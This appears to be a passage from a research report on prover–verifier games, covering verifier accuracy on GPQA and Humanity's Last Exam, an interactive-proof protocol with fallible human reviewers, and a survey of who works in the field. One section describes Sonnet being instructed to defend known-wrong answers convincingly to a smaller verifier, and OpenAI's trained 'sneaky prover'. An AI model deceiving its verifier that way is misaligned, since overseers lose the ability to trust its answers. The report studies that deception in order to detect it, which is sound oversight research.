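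Sedoc and colleagues attribute the reversal to Haiku challenging claims it partly understands and accepting those it cannot evaluate at all, but they did not test this. The reversal itself is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues put the difference at −7.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +0.1. The data do show that Haiku's acceptance did not help identify right answers on this test.

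A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, did better. Of the answers the verifier accepted, 59.0% were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the prover and Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier, the May paper reports a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The September paper withdraws that figure because the records for this pair do not show whether the prover had changed its answers.

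Sedoc and colleagues write that users can tell from the collapse, without an answer key, that the questions are too hard for the verifier. But calculating the difference in accuracy between accepted and withheld answers requires knowing which are right. Without a key, a user sees only what share of answers the verifier accepts. That share fell for Sonnet and Haiku, from 77% on GPQA to 31% on Humanity's Last Exam, but a low share doesn't necessarily mean the verifier is unreliable. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 43% of answers on GPQA, and nearly all of those were right.

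Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these tests. The newsletter author thezvi noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic was offering Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond when it answers every question, which is close to the precision GPT-5.4 reached by withholding more than half of its answers. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated". A prover with that score gets only eight of 198 questions wrong, which is too few to measure how well a verifier finds errors, so a new test of the method would need harder questions.

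### Defending answers known to be wrong

In the May experiments, the prover defended the answer it judged best. To probe soundness, Zhang and colleagues added two tests in which Sonnet was given the correct answer to each GPQA question and told to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, was not told about this. In the second test, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence.

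Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers in the first test (6.1%) and 18 in the second (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The rejections include four dialogues that ended because Sonnet did not reply in the required format.

Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often than its deliberate ones. In the ordinary GPQA run, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong initial answers (14.9%) without revision. One likely reason is that honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, while the deceptive tests also included easy questions on which Haiku could recognise a wrong answer unaided. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of wrong initial answers and 25.0% of right ones.

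The two tests therefore provide little evidence about soundness. They cover only two sets of instructions, and Sonnet was not trained to deceive its verifier, unlike the sneaky prover in the 2024 OpenAI experiment.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The September paper, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replaces the verifier's impression of an argument with checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. It builds on *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), which assumed an idealised human verifier. The September paper allows for mistakes by the verifier and bad answers from the model.

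The person here is the verifier, and the truth of the claim does not depend on what they think, whereas the protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi use human judgement as an oracle.

In the example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that a language model has written. The model claims the schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser can list every requirement this involves, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Any failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser may ask other questions, but the answers do not count as evidence.

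Whoever applies the theory has to supply three bounds for each round.

| Bound | Meaning | Value for ten requirements |
|---|---|---|
| q | Highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly | 0.9, if one requirement fails |
| c | Lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly | 0.99, assumed |
| a | Lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer | 1, assumed |

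A false claim can pass because the check missed the problem or because the person slipped. If every slip lets it pass, its chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence value starts at 1, and the organiser divides it by q̄ after each passed check. The organiser accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of false acceptance. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. If the rounds run out first, the protocol rejects the claim, though the claim may still be true.

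According to Theorem 1, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄. The evidence value M rises to M/q̄ after a pass and drops to zero after a failure, so its average after the check is at most q̄ × M/q̄ = M. A value that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The rounds need not be independent, so the model can adapt its answers to the earlier dialogue.

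Theorem 2 covers true claims. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, and K is within the limit on rounds, an honest model gets a true claim accepted with probability at least

(a₁c₁) × (a₂c₂) × … × (a_K c_K)

Every extra check therefore lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but gives a true one another chance to fail.

### Twenty-nine checks of a ten-item list

Suppose the list has ten requirements and the schedule breaks exactly one. A random check misses the conflict 90% of the time. If slips never cause the organiser to pass a false claim, the schedule has a 5.2% chance of passing 28 checks and a 4.7% chance of passing 29, so 29 checks are needed to bring false acceptance below 5%.

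That simplification matters little here, because a slip can help a false schedule pass a check only when the organiser draws the one requirement that fails. Even if every such slip lets the schedule pass, q̄ is 0.901 and the risk after 29 checks is 4.9%, still under the limit.

Slips matter far more for true schedules than for false ones. An organiser who is right 99% of the time on each check gets all 29 checks right only about 75% of the time (0.99²⁹). If each slip leads to a rejection, the organiser rejects about a quarter of true schedules. The table uses the cautious value of q̄ for false schedules and assumes that every slip on a true schedule leads to rejection.

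| Random checks | False schedule accepted | True schedule accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.3% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 12.4% | 81.8% |
| 29 | 4.9% | 74.7% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 63.6% |

No number of checks gives this organiser both a false-acceptance risk below 5% and at least an 80% chance of accepting a true schedule. The first target requires at least 29 checks, and the second allows at most 22. To accept 90% of true schedules after 29 checks, the organiser would have to slip no more than about once in 275 checks.

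The organiser would do better to check each of the ten requirements once. A schedule with a conflict would then pass only if the organiser missed it, which happens at most 1% of the time, and one without a conflict would pass at least 90% of the time. Drawing requirements at random wastes effort because some get checked more than once. If a long list has one conflict, keeping the risk of missing it below 5% takes about three times as many draws as there are requirements, so checking the whole list once is shorter.

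Zhang and colleagues calculate that the protocol needs 332 random checks for a list of 100 requirements if the organiser is right 90% of the time. If the organiser draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and otherwise follows up suspicions from the conversation, the total rises to 1,663 checks, because the theory counts only the random ones. They note that a flawless reviewer could settle the claim by going through the list once.

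Random checking saves work when each check has a good chance of exposing an error, no matter how large the task is, as in Chen, Kalai and Xi's robust computations or Freivalds' check of a matrix product.

### Small checks against one large check

Zhang and colleagues use the matrix check to ask when several small checks are better than a single complete check. They aim for a false-acceptance risk of at most 5% and at least a 90% chance of accepting a true claim. In their example, the reviewer either recomputes the product of two 20-by-20 matrices or runs Freivalds' check five times, with the same total effort and the same exact-arithmetic tool.

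Assuming the reviewer recomputes the product correctly 93.8% of the time, the risk of accepting a wrong product is up to 6.2%, which misses the first target. The five small checks meet both targets, with a 3.3% risk of accepting a wrong product and a 91.1% chance of accepting a correct one. With four checks, the risk of accepting a wrong product would be too high, and with six, the reviewer would reject too many correct products.

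The advantage of the five small checks depends on an assumed value for mental load, meaning how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.20 for the complete check. At 0.10, the complete check would also meet both targets, and it would accept 96.6% of correct products, more than the five small checks would. Nobody has measured which value is more accurate.

### The missing human data

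Both theorems need the reliability of real reviewers as an input, but the simulations included no humans, so this reliability is unmeasured. An average success rate from a trial would not be enough, because the bound c has to hold in every round after any conversation, including one where the model arranges accurate information so that the check is hard to carry out. Reviewers also tire, so a bound measured on the first check may not hold on the twenty-ninth.

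The closest human evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite, from experiments that Saunders and colleagues ran in 2020, is discouraging. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues propose a study that would give reviewers the same claims, tools and total time under three conditions. The first group would review each claim in a single pass, the second would make small checks using evidence laid out in advance, and the third would make the same checks but ask the model for the evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting up the work helps, and comparing the second and third would show whether the dialogue adds anything, which the theory leaves open.

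## Who does this research, and how much of it there is

Few groups work on prover–verifier games. Since July 2024, a total of ten people have written three papers that describe training a prover against a learned verifier in such a game. About a dozen more papers use related ideas without that training. No group appears to have run a study with human judges since OpenAI did in 2024.

### What counts as a paper in the field

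The narrow count covers papers released between July 2024 and 5 December 2026 in which a prover learns to argue for both true and false claims and the verifier judging those arguments also learns. The wide count covers papers that use the roles of untrusted prover and verifier, or study one of those roles, without training both in this way.

The papers come from web searches by title, searches for work that cites the 2024 papers, and the related-work sections of papers already found. These searches did not cover a full citation index or preprint archive, so both counts are lower bounds.

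The narrow count is three.

| Work | Group | Authors | Venue | Code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | OpenAI | 6 | Preprint, July 2024 | None found |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | University of Oxford | 2 | ICLR 2025, main conference | Yes |
| Kim and Lee | KAIST | 2 | ICLR 2026, workshop | Yes |

Only Kim and Lee's paper follows up on the OpenAI experiment. The Oxford project was already under way when OpenAI published, and Hammond and Adam-Day presented an early version at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The abstract of that version mentions only a theoretical comparison of protocols, while the abstract of the later version also mentions experiments on graphs and code. In the later version, Hammond and Adam-Day describe the OpenAI paper as concurrent work.

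The total depends heavily on the definition. Self-Play Critic and a similar system by Juneja and colleagues each train a model to plant errors for a learned critic to find. The narrow count excludes them because neither model learns to argue for correct answers, but including them under a looser definition would raise the total to five. Both counts leave out debate, which has a separate and larger literature, although it fits Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition of a prover–verifier game.

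The wide count adds 13 papers.

| Kind of work | Papers | Why the narrow count excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| Critics trained on planted errors | Self-Play Critic; Juneja and colleagues | No model learns to argue for correct answers |
| Answering from documents with hidden evidence | Deiseroth and colleagues | Fixed procedures choose what to hide |
| Theory of learned verifiers | Balcan and colleagues; *Verify to Amplify* | No prover is trained |
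| Protocols that consult human judgement or another oracle | Chen, Kalai and Xi; Guan and colleagues; Chiesa and colleagues | The verifier is a fixed algorithm |
| Two competing provers | Canetti and colleagues | Entirely theoretical |
| Dialogues with a language model | Zhang and Sedoc; Sedoc and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Neither side trains on the exchange |
| Graph problems with language-model provers | *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* | The verifier is a fixed procedure |

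Amit and colleagues' self-proving models would also belong here, but they predate the OpenAI paper. The count excludes systems such as *RL Tango* because they have no deceptive role.

At most nine separate groups produced the 13 papers, because some of the papers share authors. Zhang and Sedoc, at New York University's Stern School of Business, wrote all three dialogue papers, and Foster, who works at Amazon, joined them for the two from 2026. The two papers on learning verifiers share four authors, and two of the three researchers who wrote *How to Avoid Debate* also worked on the rewinding protocol. Most of the work drew on the older theory of interactive proofs more than on OpenAI's experiment.

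### The decoupled game's place at ICLR

Kim and Lee's paper appeared at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April. The workshop's page lists it as poster 117. It is easy to mistake for a main-conference paper because its entry on the conference website gives the abstract without naming the track.

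The workshop accepted 20 papers for short talks and 124 as posters. Reviewers judged submissions without knowing who wrote them, but the workshop was non-archival, so accepted papers do not enter formal proceedings and can still be published elsewhere. As far as the searches show, the OpenAI paper and the decoupled game have therefore not been reviewed for a main conference, while the Oxford paper has.

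The list of accepted papers also gives a rough idea of how small the topic is within research on trustworthy AI. Of the 144 titles, only Kim and Lee's mentions provers, verifiers or legibility. Six mention monitors or monitoring, which usually means having one system watch another for signs of misbehaviour. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the call for papers explicitly invited work on monitoring, and a title does not always reveal a paper's method.

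### Citations in passing and work that builds on the game

Many papers cite the two 2024 papers only as background, so a count of all citations would overstate their influence. The searches produced no reliable citation totals, but the papers they found show how researchers use the two.

As of 5 December 2026, Kim and Lee's was the only paper found that had rebuilt the OpenAI game. Self-Play Critic borrows only the sneaky role and mentions the OpenAI game mainly to explain why its own goal is different. Zhang and colleagues cover the 2021 game, the Oxford protocols and the OpenAI experiment in one sentence of their related-work section, then develop a theory that uses none of the three training methods.

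The search for this report found no paper that retrained the Oxford protocols or used the released code. Kim and Lee do not cite the Oxford work, although Hammond and Adam-Day presented it at the same conference a year earlier.

That omission matters for the theory because Kim and Lee's theorem assumes a perfect classifier and so does not cover verifiers that make mistakes. The Oxford result on one-message games addresses that case.

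### The search for a replication

A few web searches, by title and for papers citing Kirchner and colleagues, found no direct replication and no other study in which people judged solutions from a game-trained prover. A direct replication would retrain the helpful and sneaky provers over several rounds and then have people judge the solutions under a time limit. Kim and Lee's re-implementation came closest, but it had no human judges.

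Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replicate the experiment exactly because its provers and verifiers came from the company's GPT-4 family, whose weights are not public. They can only repeat the procedure with different models. That would still be a useful test, since a method that works only on one company's 2024 models would have little practical value.

The human part of the experiment would be fairly cheap to repeat. At 45 seconds each, the judgements in OpenAI's main study took at most about 200 hours, which would cost about $10,000 at an assumed $50 an hour, plus the cost of recruiting and instructing the contractors. A smaller study comparing only the first and last rounds of the game would cost less.

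### Staff and money

The OpenAI paper has six authors, all of whom worked on it in the company's Superalignment Games team. Three of them, Harri Edwards, Jan Leike and Yuri Burda, had left the company by the time the paper came out. The two lead authors, Kirchner and Yining Chen, contributed equally and tossed a coin to decide whose name went first.

OpenAI helped to fund the Oxford work through a Superalignment Fast Grant, from a programme it set up for outside research. The work also received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants for work on risks from advanced AI. OpenAI employed the team behind another of the three papers.

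Kim and Lee, at KAIST, thank the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, a South Korean state funding agency, for a grant under the university's Artificial Intelligence Graduate School Program. Judging by the program's name, the grant seems to be general support for the graduate school rather than funding for research on prover–verifier games.

Neither of the later teams appears to work mainly on the topic. Kim began a doctorate at KAIST in 2025 and lists several interests, including scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), AI forecasting, and tools that help groups think together. Kim's earlier publications cover subjects such as choosing training data for models of physical systems.

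Adam-Day's record is similar. As of July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, listed four publications by Adam-Day, two of them versions of "Neural Interactive Proofs" and two about the mathematics of graph neural networks. The index covers only certain conferences and journals, so it could miss a follow-up released as a preprint.

### Why so few papers followed

The loss of accuracy, or legibility tax, is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The Self-Play Critic team cited it when explaining why they trained a critic but no prover. But Kim and Lee wrote their paper to solve the same problem. There is no record of how many others considered the method and decided against it.

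Competing methods probably drew researchers away too. In the OpenAI game, the verifier never sees arguments for both sides at once, so Kirchner and colleagues compare it to *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggested that consultancy works less well than debate. Zhang and colleagues summarise results in which both human and model judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. One reason was that consultants hid the relevant evidence.

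Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues, in which training debaters made judges more accurate but training consultants did not. By the end of 2024, researchers choosing a project therefore had published reasons to prefer debate. These reasons were weaker for mathematics, because much of this work used questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. The stronger party in that setup has more information, whereas in the OpenAI game it has more ability. None of the papers found reports that researchers abandoned prover–verifier games for debate.

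Training takes more compute than in ordinary reinforcement learning because both models restart every round, so eight rounds need about eight times as much training as one. Kim and Lee's experience suggests that this is a burden but does not rule out small teams. They saved work by training only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on to their translator's weights. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in the matrix. They still ran out of time on their version of the OpenAI game.

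Cost is a better explanation for the lack of work on large models. OpenAI's team found the useful range of verifier sizes only because it could train many combinations of prover and verifier. A university group can afford to train one or two, at a much smaller scale, so it would not know whether a failure came from the method or from a poor choice of verifier.

The departures from OpenAI explain less of the pattern. Half of the project's authors left, which made a sequel from the same team less likely, and the searches found none. But the departures do not explain why other companies and universities did not take up the method, especially as the OpenAI team had hoped that others would work on the problem. The searches found no author who has publicly linked the lack of follow-up to the departures.

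Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledged in 2025 that the training was difficult to get working, and this difficulty may also have kept results from being published. Their project uploaded provers to Hugging Face without results. These could be failed experiments, unfinished ones or preparation for a future paper, but they show that more work has been done than the number of papers suggests.
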